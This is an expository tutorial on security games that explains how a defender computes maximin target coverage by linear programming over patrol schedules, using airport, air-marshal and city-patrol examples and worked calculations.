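# Computing a defender's maximin coverage by linear programming over a finite set of patrol schedules

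## Security games, patrol schedules and linear programs

A security game is a game-theoretic model of an attacker and a defender who has too few guards to protect every target. The targets might be airport terminals, flights or neighbourhoods. The defender chooses a patrol plan, usually a randomized one, and the attacker learns the plan and then strikes exactly one target. Each feasible patrol is called a schedule, and a single schedule often protects several targets. If the defender can put all its schedules in a finite list, it can use a linear program, a standard optimization tool, to work out how often to run each one so that the least protected target is as well protected as possible. That target's level of protection is the defender's maximin coverage.

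### Why a predictable patrol fails

Take two targets, A and B, and one guard who can stand at only one of them. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, give sample payoffs for an attack on a target. If the target has a guard, the attack is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker. If it has none, the attack is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. Suppose both A and B have these payoffs. If the guard always stands at A, the attacker strikes B and collects 30. Alternating between A and B does no better, because an attacker who has watched for a week knows whose turn it is today. (Police at Los Angeles International Airport used to alternate their checkpoints in roughly this way, according to Pita, Jain and colleagues, in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security*.)

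If the guard instead tosses a fair coin each morning to choose which target to protect, the attacker may know the odds but cannot know that day's result. Attacking either target then gives the attacker an expected payoff of ½(−10) + ½(30) = 10. The defender's expected payoff rises from −20 to ½(5) + ½(−20) = −7.5 without a second guard.

The fair coin is right only because the targets have the same payoffs. If the attacker's payoff for an unguarded B rises from 30 to 50 and the other payoffs stay the same, the coin makes B worth 20 to the attacker and A only 10, so the attacker always goes to B. The defender does better to guard B with probability 0.6 and A with 0.4. Each target is then worth 14 to the attacker, and the defender's average loss from an attack on B falls from 7.5 to 5.

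The last step assumes that an indifferent attacker chooses B, though the attacker could equally choose A, where the defender would lose 10. Breaking ties in the defender's favor is the usual convention. It is fairly harmless because the defender can make the attacker strictly prefer B by guarding it with probability 0.599, which gives up about 0.025.

### Commitment and best response

Commitment means the defender fixes its probabilities first and cannot change them once the attacker has reacted. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff given what the other side is doing. For the attacker, it is the target with the highest expected payoff under the defender's probabilities. A game in which a leader commits and a follower responds is called a Stackelberg game, which economists first used to model competition between two firms. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium,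 the leader makes the best available commitment and the follower best-responds, breaking ties in the leader's favor.

In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues use a small game to show that a player can benefit from moving first in full view of the opponent. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
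| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

If both players move at once, the leader plays Top, which gives it one more than Bottom in either column. The follower anticipates this and plays Left, so the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to a coin toss between Top and Bottom, the follower expects ½ from Left and 1 from Right. The follower therefore plays Right, and the leader averages 3.5. The leader gains by committing to sometimes play Bottom, which it would otherwise never play.

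Being able to commit to probabilities never lowers the leader's equilibrium payoff, a result that Kiekintveld and colleagues take from the game theorists von Stengel and Zamir. Committing to a single fixed action can lower it, as in rock-paper-scissors, where a player who announces "rock" and must play it loses to an opponent who responds with paper.

All of this assumes that the attacker watches the patrols. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that some attackers won't go to the expense, or can't, for instance when officers work undercover and no insider will talk. Air marshals do work undercover, so this problem affects one of the model's main applications. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the defender often doesn't need to know whether the attacker is watching. If every part of a feasible patrol is itself a feasible patrol, and the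 attacker strikes only one target, then the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy in the game where both sides move at the same time.

### What a schedule is

With one guard and two targets, the defender chooses a probability for each target directly, but real patrols seldom allow this. An air marshal who flies out of Los Angeles has to get back, so *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) defines a marshal's schedule as a legal tour of flights that returns to the city of origin. The simplest tour is two flights, one out and one back. Timing rules out other combinations. Tsai and colleagues observe that no marshal can protect both a 10:00 flight from New York to Los Angeles and a 10:30 flight from London to Chicago.

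A schedule can therefore be written as a row of numbers, one for each target. With three flights, (1, 1, 0) is a tour that protects the first two and (0, 1, 1) is one that protects the last two. Suppose a single marshal has only these two options. As Kiekintveld and colleagues note, the defender then cannot protect flights 1 and 3 half the time each while leaving flight 2 unprotected, because both tours include flight 2.

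Song, Ling and Fang (2023), in *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules*, instead consider a police patrol that crosses a city from a fixed start to a fixed end, passing through one neighbourhood in each of several layers. Each route is a schedule that covers the neighbourhoods along it. Coverage is a quantity, such as the average number of officers in a neighbourhood, so an entry can be any non-negative number. The force can also split up to reach more neighbourhoods with fewer officers in each. Sending half of it down each of two routes gives the same average coverage as sending everyone down each route half the time. Either way, the defender chooses a schedule mixture, meaning non-negative weights, one for each schedule, that add up to one.

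### From Los Angeles airport to the air marshals

In August 2007, the Los Angeles airport police began using ARMOR, a program that randomizes road checkpoints and, later, canine patrols. Its designers could list every option because even the largest canine problem had only 784 possible deployments over eight terminals. The Federal Air Marshal Service had a much bigger problem. US airlines were operating about 29,000 flights a day, according to the GAO, the congressional audit office, and marshals could board only some of them. There are about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to assign even 10 guards to 100 targets.

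Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided this in 2009 with a compact model. Its payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether that target is protected, so a plan's value can be calculated from each target's probability of being protected. Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, credits this work with introducing security games. IRIS, the marshals' scheduling software, uses an algorithm from the same paper and went into limited use in October 2009. Sinha, Fang and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg Security Games*, survey later applications, including Coast Guard patrols in Boston, New York and other ports, wildlife protection in Uganda and Malaysia, and fare inspection on the Los Angeles Metro.

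It is hard to say how much safer any of this made people. Pita and colleagues calculated that on one Friday three canine units placed by ARMOR would earn the police a payoff of 1.37, while six placed uniformly at random would earn −1.47. The gap is large, but it was calculated within the model, for an attacker who behaves as modelled. They also report several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car, but these are weak evidence about attackers who saw the checkpoints and stayed away.

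### Two ideas of what coverage does

The air marshal model and the neighbourhood model differ in more than scenery. In the first, coverage changes what an attack yields. Each target comes with four payoffs, as A and B did above, and if a target has protection with probability *c*, each side's expected payoff from an attack on it is

*c* × (payoff if covered) + (1 − *c*) × (payoff if uncovered).

Korzhyk and colleagues require that protection always help the defender and hurt the attacker, but not that the two sides' payoffs be exact opposites. In the deployed systems, the payoffs are not exact opposites. For example, an attacker caught by police at a checkpoint may still value the publicity.

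Song and colleagues assume instead that payoffs do not depend on coverage. An attack always succeeds, and coverage only affects which target is attacked. The attacker strikes a least-covered target. Each defender has a preference order, which ranks the targets by which it would rather see attacked, so no payoff numbers are needed. Their example is a determined terrorist whom officers could not stop, but whom heavy policing would deter from attacking a crowded district, so that the attack happens in a less populated one. They use this model for several defenders at once, such as local and federal police, who share a city and disagree about which parts of it matter most.

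In the four-payoff model, more protection on the target under attack always helps the defender. But in the steering model, a defender who would rather see the warehouse district attacked than the market gains nothing from officers in the warehouse district, and they may do harm by pushing the attack towards the market.

In the steering model, a defender who wants to keep an attack away from a group of targets must cover every one of them more heavily than the place where it would prefer the attack to fall. The lowest coverage in the group matters so much because the attack can still go to a single target that has too little. The maximin coverage is the highest value that this lowest coverage can reach under any mixture of patrol schedules. With one guard and two targets, A and B, it is one half, because any uneven split leaves one target below that.

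Game theorists more often apply "maximin" to payoffs than to coverage, and the two uses can lead to different plans. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets that are equally valuable to the attacker but not to the defender. The defender maximizes her own worst-case payoff with coverage of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, but maximizes the lowest coverage with 1/3 on each target. In this example, equal coverage also minimizes the attacker's best payoff.

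### Linear programs and polynomial time

A linear program is a problem of making some quantity as large or as small as possible, where the quantity and all the restrictions are linear: variables appear multiplied by constants and added up, never multiplied by each other. Suppose a long patrol costs 3 and gives an hour at the port and an hour at the station, while a short patrol costs 1 and gives an hour at the port only. The port needs at least five hours and the station at least two. With *x* long patrols and *y* short ones, the linear program is to

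minimize 3*x* + *y*, subject to *x* + *y* ≥ 5, *x* ≥ 2 and *y* ≥ 0.

The minimum cost is 9, at *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. The variables may take fractional values, which is awkward for counting patrols but suitable for probabilities. The permitted pairs (*x*, *y*) form a region with straight edges, and the best answer is at one of its corners. Any linear program has a best answer at a corner, provided that its region has corners and a best answer exists. The simplex method, the oldest widely used algorithm, moves along the edges from corner to corner, improving the objective as it goes.

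An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size. Doubling the input size from 50 to 100 multiplies the work by eight if the number of steps grows like *n*³, but by about 10¹⁵ if it grows like 2ⁿ. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, describes linear programming as a striking example of theory and practice advancing each other. The simplex method was fast on typical problems but slow in the worst case. Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time algorithm in 1979, and Narendra Karmarkar followed in 1984 with an interior-point method, which moves through the interior of the feasible region. Methods developed from Karmarkar's are now important for solving large problems.

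Those guarantees still depend on how many digits the input numbers have. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that in November 2026 OpenAI released AI-produced work that includes a strongly polynomial algorithm, which removes this dependence. The same release includes a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so on some problems even the shortest path along the edges between two corners has more steps than any polynomial bound allows. The older guarantees are enough for patrol planning.

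A linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the size of its input. For a defender, the input is the list of schedules, with one number for each target in each schedule, and the list can be very long. A city with ten layers of four neighbourhoods, and roads between every pair in adjacent layers, has 4¹⁰ routes, a little over a million. Conitzer reports that finding the best commitment is NP-hard when the attacker may be any of several types with different payoffs, so a polynomial algorithm for that problem very probably doesn't exist.

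A defender with a manageable list of schedules and one kind of attacker still has three questions to answer. The first is how much coverage a given mixture of schedules gives each target. The second is which mixture makes the lowest coverage as high as possible. The third is how to search through the targets that might be attacked, since the attacker chooses one only after seeing the plan, and how many linear programs that search will take.

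## How a mixture of schedules becomes coverage of each target

Each target's coverage is a weighted average of what the schedules put on it. If the defender runs schedule *z* with weight *x*(*z*), and that schedule puts coverage *s*_z(*j*) on target *j*, the target receives

*v*(*j*) = *x*(1) *s*₁(*j*) + *x*(2) *s*₂(*j*) + … + *x*(*S*) *s*_S(*j*),

where *S* is the number of schedules. The coverage vector *v* lists these averages, one for each of the *T* targets. Korzhyk and colleagues work out the case of a single air marshal who flies the tours (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) equally often:

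| | Tour 1 | Tour 2 | Coverage at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight 1** | 1 | 0 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 |
| **Flight 2** | 1 | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| **Flight 3** | 0 | 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 |

The two tour columns form a matrix *A*, with a row for each target and a column for each schedule. The coverage of the targets is *v* = *Ax*, where *x* contains the schedule weights. Coverage is linear in these weights, so a linear program can handle it.

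The attainable set is the set of all coverage vectors that some mixture can produce. With weight *p* on tour 1 and 1 − *p* on tour 2, the marshal's coverage is (*p*, 1, 1 − *p*). As *p* runs from 0 to 1, these vectors form a straight line between the two tours. If the marshal could also fly (1, 0, 1), the attainable set would be the triangle with the three tours at its corners. In general, the attainable set is the convex hull of the schedules, which is the set of all their weighted averages and the smallest convex set that contains them. Each of its corners is a schedule. *The Mysteries of Security Games* (Xu, 2016) describes feasible coverage in this way.

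The total coverage of a vector is not enough to tell whether the vector is attainable. Every mixture of the marshal's two tours has a total of 2, but the vector (1, 0, 1), which also totals 2, is not attainable. The total would be enough if each of *k* guards could stand at any one target. In *Robust Solutions for Multi-Defender Stackelberg Security Games*, Mutzari, Aumann and Kraus (2022) note that the defender can then achieve any probabilities that total at most *k*.

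### Clearance and the subset rule

So far, a marshal on a tour has to protect every flight on it. Song and colleagues call this requirement clearance. Under clearance, a coverage vector *v* is attainable if and only if there are non-negative weights *x*, adding up to one, with

*v*(*j*) = Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for every target *j*.

The subset rule lets a patrol do less than its schedule contains. It replaces the equals sign: a non-negative vector *v* is attainable if and only if some such weights satisfy

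*v*(*j*) ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for every target *j*.

For the marshal, the line segment from (0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 0) then expands into a solid prism containing every non-negative vector with *v*(2) ≤ 1 and *v*(1) + *v*(3) ≤ 1. The prism includes (0.5, 0, 0.5), which the marshal could not achieve under clearance.

Under the rule that Korzhyk and colleagues call "subsets of schedules are schedules" (SSAS), any subset of the targets in a feasible patrol is also a feasible patrol. Dropping targets from patrols can't raise coverage, and a short proof shows that the defender can reach every smaller coverage vector this way.

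Suppose a mixture produces *v*, and the defender wants a vector *v*′ whose entries are nonnegative and no larger than those of *v*. Let *j* be a target with too much coverage. For each schedule that includes *j*, the defender can move the fraction (*v*(*j*) − *v*′(*j*)) / *v*(*j*) of its weight to the same schedule without *j*. This lowers the coverage of *j* to *v*′(*j*) and leaves every other target's coverage unchanged, because the two schedules differ only in *j*. The weights still add up to one, so the result is still a mixture. Repeating this for each remaining target with too much coverage produces *v*′ after at most *T* rounds.

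For example, to reduce flight 2's coverage from 1 to 0.25 in (0.5, 1, 0.5), we move a fraction 0.75 of each tour's weight to its shortened version, (1, 0, 0) or (0, 0, 1). Each tour had weight 0.5, so it keeps 0.125 and its shortened version gets 0.375. Flights 1 and 3 each still have coverage 0.125 + 0.375 = 0.5, while flight 2 has 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.25.

When coverage is a number of officers, a quicker way is for the defender to keep the same mixture and have every patrol deliver only the fraction *v*′(*j*) / *v*(*j*) of its scheduled coverage at target *j*.

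Letting a guard cover only some of a schedule's targets can't raise the coverage of the least protected target, so the maximin coverage is the same under both rules. It can still help a defender who cares which target is attacked. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game with one guard, four targets and two schedules, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is guarded and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if guarded and −3 if not. If targets 1 and 2 have coverage *c*₁ and *c*₂, the attacker expects 5 − 3*c*₁ from target 1 and 4 − *c*₂ from target 2. Targets 3 and 4 are never worth attacking.

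Under clearance, *c*₁ and *c*₂ are equal, and once they pass one half, the attacker switches to target 2. The defender therefore does best by sending the guard to {1, 2} half the time and wasting the other half on {3, 4}, for an expected payoff of 9.5. Under the subset rule, the guard can go to {1, 2} every day and skip target 1 a third of the time. The attacker then expects a payoff of 3 from either target and chooses target 1 when tied, so the defender gets about 9.67.

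Whether a defender may use the rule depends on the patrol. Korzhyk and colleagues count Los Angeles airport, where each unit covers one place, and port patrols among the cases that satisfy it. Song and colleagues consider it reasonable for a patroller to relax deliberately in a low-priority area to encourage attacks there. The rule is harder to apply to air marshals, because they have to fly the whole tour. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but Korzhyk and colleagues point out that the marshal would have to commit to not intervening in a hijacking, and the attacker would have to believe it. The same doubt arises for any officer who has to pass through a place while supposedly not guarding it, but not for a patrol that can stay away from the target. The choice of rule matters even more with two defenders, because clearance can leave such a game without an equilibrium.

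### Probabilities, officers and overlapping patrols

For a single marshal, *v*(*j*) is the probability that the marshal protects flight *j*. In the neighbourhood model, the same formula gives an average number of officers instead.

With two officers and two routes that share no neighbourhoods, the defender could send one officer down each route every day, or toss a coin to choose one route for both. Either way, each neighbourhood gets an average of one officer. But if one officer is enough to stop an attack, the first plan stops every attack and the second stops only half. Song and colleagues can use the average because officers never stop an attack in their model. In the four-payoff model, it would be a mistake to use the average in place of the probability that a target is covered.

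Coverage is additive if every guard at a target counts, and capped if a second guard at the same target adds nothing. Korzhyk and colleagues use capped coverage, and Xu gives the usual reason, which is the model's assumption that a single guard already protects a target perfectly. If two marshals fly tours 1 and 2 on the same day, additive coverage is (1, 2, 1) and capped coverage is (1, 1, 1).

A single defender can still use the linear map with capped coverage, but each column of the matrix must then describe a complete deployment of all the guards, with the cap already applied. Capping the averages afterwards gives wrong answers. In the example of the two officers, their average of one under the coin toss would count as full protection. Listing complete deployments requires more columns. With 100 tours, two interchangeable marshals have 5,050 possible deployments, and three have 171,700.

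Defenders who act separately don't choose from a joint list. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues, 2020) describes two navies that each send a vessel to the same place with probability 0.5. If they decide independently, at least one vessel is there with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and both are there a quarter of the time, which wastes one of them. If they synchronize so that exactly one vessel is always there, coverage rises to 1 with no extra effort from either navy.

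For independent defenders with probabilities *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, capped coverage is

1 − (1 − *x*₁)(1 − *x*₂) ….

Multiplying the defenders' choices together makes coverage nonlinear. Song and colleagues avoid the product by adding the defenders' coverage vectors. This keeps coverage linear, but a tenth officer in a neighbourhood then adds as much as the first.

### What the coverage vector leaves out

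Suppose a defender can guard any two of four targets. One mixture guards {1, 2} half the time and {3, 4} half the time. Another guards {1, 3} half the time and {2, 4} half the time. Both give every target coverage 0.5, so they have the same coverage vector. But the first guards targets 1 and 2 together half the time, and the second never does.

An attacker who strikes once, without seeing that day's patrol, has no use for this information, because the expected payoff from attacking target *j* depends only on *v*(*j*). The same can hold for an attacker who hits several targets at once. *Additive Security Games* (Clanin and Bhattacharya, 2022) studies attackers who collect the sum of the payoffs from the targets they hit. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, however the patrols pair the targets up, so the separate probabilities are enough to calculate the attacker's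 expected total.

This fails when two targets together are worth more or less than the sum of their separate values. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (Wang and Shroff, 2017) gives the example of a 20-node network. Destroying node 1 or node 2 alone is worth 39 to the attacker, but destroying both is worth 238 because that splits the network. Nodes 3 and 4 are worth 75 each but only 142 together.

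Suppose these nodes are the four targets and the attacker strikes 1 and 2 together. Against the mixture of {1, 2} and {3, 4}, both are open half the time, and the attacker gets an average of 119. Against the mixture of {1, 3} and {2, 4}, exactly one is open at any time, and the attacker gets an average of 39. If the targets' values simply added up, the average would be 39 against either mixture. A strike on 3 and 4 yields 71 against the first mixture and 75 against the second. If the attacker can hit any single node or either of these two pairs, its best result is 119 against the first mixture and 75 against the second, although both mixtures have the same coverage vector.

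Timing causes a similar problem. *Facing Multiple Attacks in Adversarial Patrolling Games with Alarmed Targets* (2018) describes a case in which two targets are close enough together for one guard to deal with simultaneous attacks on both. But an attacker who strikes one target, waits for the guard to leave the other and then strikes that one is sure to succeed at one or both. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (Mutzari, Deb and colleagues, 2025) uses a coverage vector only for games that last one step. In longer games, the defender needs a plan that sets each drone's next move based on the last known positions of both sides' drones and the targets already lost.

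The pairing also matters if the attacker strikes only once but can watch a target first. In the mixture of {1, 2} and {3, 4}, one look at target 1 reveals the whole deployment. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, calculate how much such a look can lower the defender's payoff. In their game, two guards protect four targets, and the best coverage without any leak is (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the defender an expected payoff of 0. Suppose the defender produces this coverage by guarding {1, 2} two thirds of the time and {3, 4} otherwise. If the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard, the payoff drops to −4/3. With the same coverage spread over all six pairs, it drops only to −8/9.

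The defender's best reply to the leak uses a different coverage vector. One guard stays at target 1 every day, so observing that target reveals nothing. The other guard goes to target 2 with probability 5/9 and to targets 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each. The payoff is then −1/3.

A defender often won't know which target the attacker can watch. For that case, Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, recommend keeping the coverage vector and choosing the most random mixture that produces it, measured by entropy, −Σ *x*(*z*) log *x*(*z*). With four targets at 0.5 each, this mixture gives each of the six pairs of targets weight 1/6. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 then knows only that each other target has a guard with probability 1/3, whereas under the two-patrol mixture the attacker would know that two targets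 were unguarded.

Randomness can't remove the problem completely. The same paper proves that, if all guards are always in use, an attacker who observes any target with coverage strictly between 0 and 1 learns something about the others. It also criticizes standard algorithms for favouring mixtures of only a few patrols, which are quick to compute but make the patrol in use easy to infer.

### From coverage back to patrols

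A coverage vector is not yet an instruction to anyone, so a defender who has settled on one still needs a mixture that produces it. With a finite list of schedules, this is a linear feasibility problem, which is a linear program with nothing to maximize: find weights *x* such that

*Ax* = *v*, Σ_z *x*(*z*) = 1 and *x*(*z*) ≥ 0 for every *z*.

Under the subset rule, *Ax* ≥ *v* replaces the first condition. If no weights satisfy the conditions, *v* is not attainable.

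For the marshal's two tours, only the mixture *x* = (0.3, 0.7) produces the coverage vector (0.3, 1, 0.7). No mixture produces (0.3, 0.8, 0.7) under clearance, because flight 2 always gets coverage 1. Under the subset rule, the same weights produce it if the marshal skips flight 2 a fifth of the time. Defenders who compute coverage without a list of schedules may end up with a vector that no mixture achieves.

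Under clearance, the defender never needs to mix more than *T* + 1 schedules. The problem has *T* + 1 equations, one for each target and one for the total weight, and a corner solution has at most that many non-zero weights. Xu gives the same bound. The city with ten layers of four neighbourhoods had over a million routes but only 40 targets, so a mixture of at most 41 routes can produce any attainable coverage. A defender who expects the attacker to watch in real time may prefer to mix more routes, for the reasons above.

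For each patrol, the defender lays the schedules' weights end to end from 0 to 1, picks a new random point in that range and runs the schedule whose segment contains it. With *x* = (0.3, 0.7), a point below 0.3 selects tour 1 and any other point selects tour 2. If the subset rule is in use, another random draw decides which targets to skip.

If each guard can cover any single target, the defender can draw a patrol directly from the coverage vector. Xu and colleagues mention a method for this, comb sampling, in their paper on leaks. For two guards and coverage (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3), the defender lays segments of these four lengths end to end along a line of length 2. The defender then picks a random point in the first half, marks a second point 1 further along, and guards the two targets whose segments contain the points. This produces {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 4} with probability 1/3 each, which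 gives every target the right coverage.

A large force may not need a random draw. With ten officers and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, three officers can take the first route and seven the second every day. With five officers, the shares would be 1.5 and 3.5, so the defender tosses a coin each day to decide whether to send one officer or two down the first route, and the rest take the second.

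## The linear program for maximin coverage

A defender may want to protect only some of the targets, such as those where an attack would do the most harm. Let *U* be the set of these targets. A coverage vector *v* guarantees *U* a certain level of protection, which is the smallest *v*(*j*) among the targets *j* in *U*. The maximin coverage of *U* is the highest level that any attainable vector can guarantee:

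*M*(*U*) = max over attainable *v* of ( min over *j* in *U* of *v*(*j*) ).

### Turning a minimum into linear constraints

Each target's coverage is linear in the schedule weights, but the minimum coverage across targets is only piecewise linear, because the least-covered target can change as the defender moves weight from one schedule to another. A linear program needs a linear objective, so it can't use this minimum directly.

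The standard remedy is to add a variable *h*, require that it not exceed the coverage of any target in *U*, and maximize it. For any fixed mixture, the largest allowed *h* is the lowest coverage in *U*, so maximizing over all mixtures gives *M*(*U*). The same method would not work for minimizing the lowest coverage, because *h* could decrease without limit and still satisfy every constraint.

Song and colleagues write the program under the subset rule as follows:

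maximize *h*, subject to

- *v*(*t*) ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*t*) for every target *t*,
- *v*(*j*) ≥ *h* for every target *j* in *U*,
- Σ_z *x*(*z*) = 1, and *x*(*z*) ≥ 0 for every schedule *z*.

The first line says that *v* is attainable, and the second that it guarantees *h* throughout *U*. Together they imply that *h* ≤ *v*(*j*) ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for each *j* in *U*, so we can drop *v* altogether:

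maximize *h*, subject to

- *h* ≤ Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for every target *j* in *U*,
- Σ_z *x*(*z*) = 1, and *x*(*z*) ≥ 0 for every schedule *z*.

The shorter program gives the same maximin coverage, because any solution of it becomes a solution of the longer one if we set each *v*(*t*) to the full coverage that the mixture produces. The shorter program has *S* + 1 variables and, apart from the sign conditions, |*U*| + 1 constraints, where |*U*| is the number of targets in *U*. For the city with ten layers of four neighbourhoods, it has 1,048,577 variables but 41 constraints, even if *U* contains every neighbourhood.

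The shorter program also works under clearance, which would change the first "≤" in the longer program to "=" but leave the shorter one unchanged. Under the subset rule, the defender can also trim surplus coverage so that every target in *U* gets exactly *M*(*U*) and every other target gets zero. Song and colleagues' equilibrium algorithm returns coverage in this trimmed form.

The program has an optimal solution as long as *U* contains at least one target. Any single schedule satisfies the constraints when *h* is set to its lowest coverage in *U*, and *h* can never exceed the largest coverage value in the schedules. But the solution can be useless if *U* contains a target that no schedule reaches, because then *M*(*U*) = 0 and every mixture is optimal, even one that leaves the rest of *U* uncovered. It makes sense to check for unreachable targets before running the program.

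### A worked example

Suppose there are three targets, and the defender can send its force out on three schedules:

*s*₁ = (4, 1, 0), *s*₂ = (0, 2, 3), *s*₃ = (1, 1, 1).

With *U* = {1, 2, 3}, the program is to maximize *h* subject to

- *h* ≤ 4*x*(1) + *x*(3),
- *h* ≤ *x*(1) + 2*x*(2) + *x*(3),
- *h* ≤ 3*x*(2) + *x*(3),

with non-negative weights that add up to one.

If *s*₁ has weight *p*, *s*₂ has weight 1 − *p* and *s*₃ has weight 0, the three targets get coverage 4*p*, 2 − *p* and 3 − 3*p*.

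| *p* | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Target 1 has the lowest coverage when *p* is below 0.4, target 2 when *p* is between 0.4 and 0.5, and target 3 when *p* is above 0.5. The lowest coverage therefore peaks at *p* = 0.4, where targets 1 and 2 each have coverage of 1.6 and target 3 has 1.8.

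Bringing *s*₃ back doesn't help. It gives each target 1, and the mixture just found gives each target at least 1.6. Whatever weight the defender puts on *s*₃ would do more good everywhere if it went to *s*₁ and *s*₂ in the ratio 2 to 3. The optimal weights are therefore (0.4, 0.6, 0), and *M*({1, 2, 3}) = 1.6. (The dual program gives a quicker proof that no mixture beats 1.6.)

The best mixture leaves out *s*₃, even though it is the only schedule that covers the targets equally. Two uneven schedules do better because each covers the targets that the other covers poorly, and they provide more coverage in total. A schedule that covers the targets equally would enter the best mixture only if it gave every target more than 1.6.

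The example also shows why the constraints on *h* have to be inequalities. If clearance applies and the defender insists on exactly equal coverage, targets 1 and 2 are equal only if 3*x*(1) = 2*x*(2), and targets 2 and 3 only if *x*(1) = *x*(2). Both weights must then be zero, so the defender can use only *s*₃, which gives a coverage of 1. Insisting on equality would therefore lower coverage at the least-covered target by 0.6. Under the subset rule, the defender can equalize coverage without this loss, because patrols on *s*₂ can deliver eight ninths of their scheduled coverage at target 3, which brings all three targets to 1.6.

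### What happens as the set of targets grows

The same three schedules give a different answer for each set of targets:

| *U* | *M*(*U*) | Best weights | Full coverage | Trimmed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 4 | (1, 0, 0) | (4, 1, 0) | (4, 0, 0) |
| {2} | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 0) |
| {3} | 3 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |
| {1, 2} | 1.6 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (1.6, 1.6, 1.8) | (1.6, 1.6, 0) |
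| {1, 3} | 12/7 ≈ 1.71 | (3/7, 4/7, 0) | (12/7, 11/7, 12/7) | (12/7, 0, 12/7) |
| {2, 3} | 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 2, 3) | (0, 2, 2) |
| {1, 2, 3} | 1.6 | (0.4, 0.6, 0) | (1.6, 1.6, 1.8) | (1.6, 1.6, 1.6) |

Adding a target to *U* never raises *M*(*U*). For any given mixture, the minimum over a set is at most the minimum over any subset, and this remains true when the defender picks the best mixture for each. Adding a target can leave the guarantee unchanged, as when target 3 is added to {2}, because *s*₂ is already the best schedule for target 2 and gives target 3 even more coverage. Adding target 2 to {1} reduces the guarantee from 4 to 1.6.

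How far can *M* fall? When coverage is additive, it helps to ask how large a force the defender would need. The present force guarantees *M*(*U*), so a guarantee of one unit on every target in *U* takes 1/*M*(*U*) times the present force. Target 1 alone needs a quarter of the force, and target 3 alone needs a third. A defender could always protect the two with separate detachments, so together they need at most 1/4 + 1/3 = 7/12 of it. In general, for any two sets *U* and *W*,

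1/*M*(*U* ∪ *W*) ≤ 1/*M*(*U*) + 1/*M*(*W*).

The two sides are equal for targets 1 and 3 because neither *s*₁ nor *s*₂ protects both. For targets 1 and 2, separate detachments would need 1/4 + 1/2 = 0.75 of the force, but 0.625 is enough because the patrols that protect target 1 also provide some coverage of target 2.

The required force is itself the answer to a linear program. If *w*(*z*) is the amount of force on schedule *z*, the defender has to

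minimize Σ_z *w*(*z*), subject to Σ_z *w*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) ≥ 1 for every *j* in *U*, and *w*(*z*) ≥ 0.

When *M*(*U*) is positive, this is the maximin program with every weight divided by *h*. In the example, *w* = (0.25, 0.375, 0), which sums to 0.625, or 1/1.6. Dividing each entry by this sum recovers the weights 0.4 and 0.6.

Song and colleagues set *M* of the empty set to +∞. With no targets to protect, no constraint bounds *h* from above, so the program has no maximum and a solver would report it as unbounded. Infinity is the only value that makes sense, because *M* can't rise when a target joins the set, so *M* of the empty set must be at least as large as *M*({*j*}) for any schedules, and because the force needed to protect nothing should be zero. In software, the empty set needs a separate check before the solver runs. This case arises, for instance, when an equilibrium test uses the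 set of targets that a defender would rather see attacked than its favourite.

### Targets of unequal value

Equal coverage is a poor goal if an attack on one target would do much more damage than an attack on another. The program needs only a small change. In the four-payoff model, the defender's expected payoff from an attack is an increasing linear function of coverage. Write it as *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) *v*(*j*), where *a*(*j*) is the payoff with no coverage and *b*(*j*) > 0 is the gain from each unit of coverage. The constraints on *h* become

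*h* ≤ *a*(*j*) + *b*(*j*) Σ_z *x*(*z*) *s*_z(*j*) for every *j* in *U*,

and the rest of the program stays as it was. The variable *h* is now the defender's worst payoff instead of the lowest coverage. It will often be negative, which can catch out a programmer, since some solvers assume that variables are non-negative unless the user specifies otherwise.

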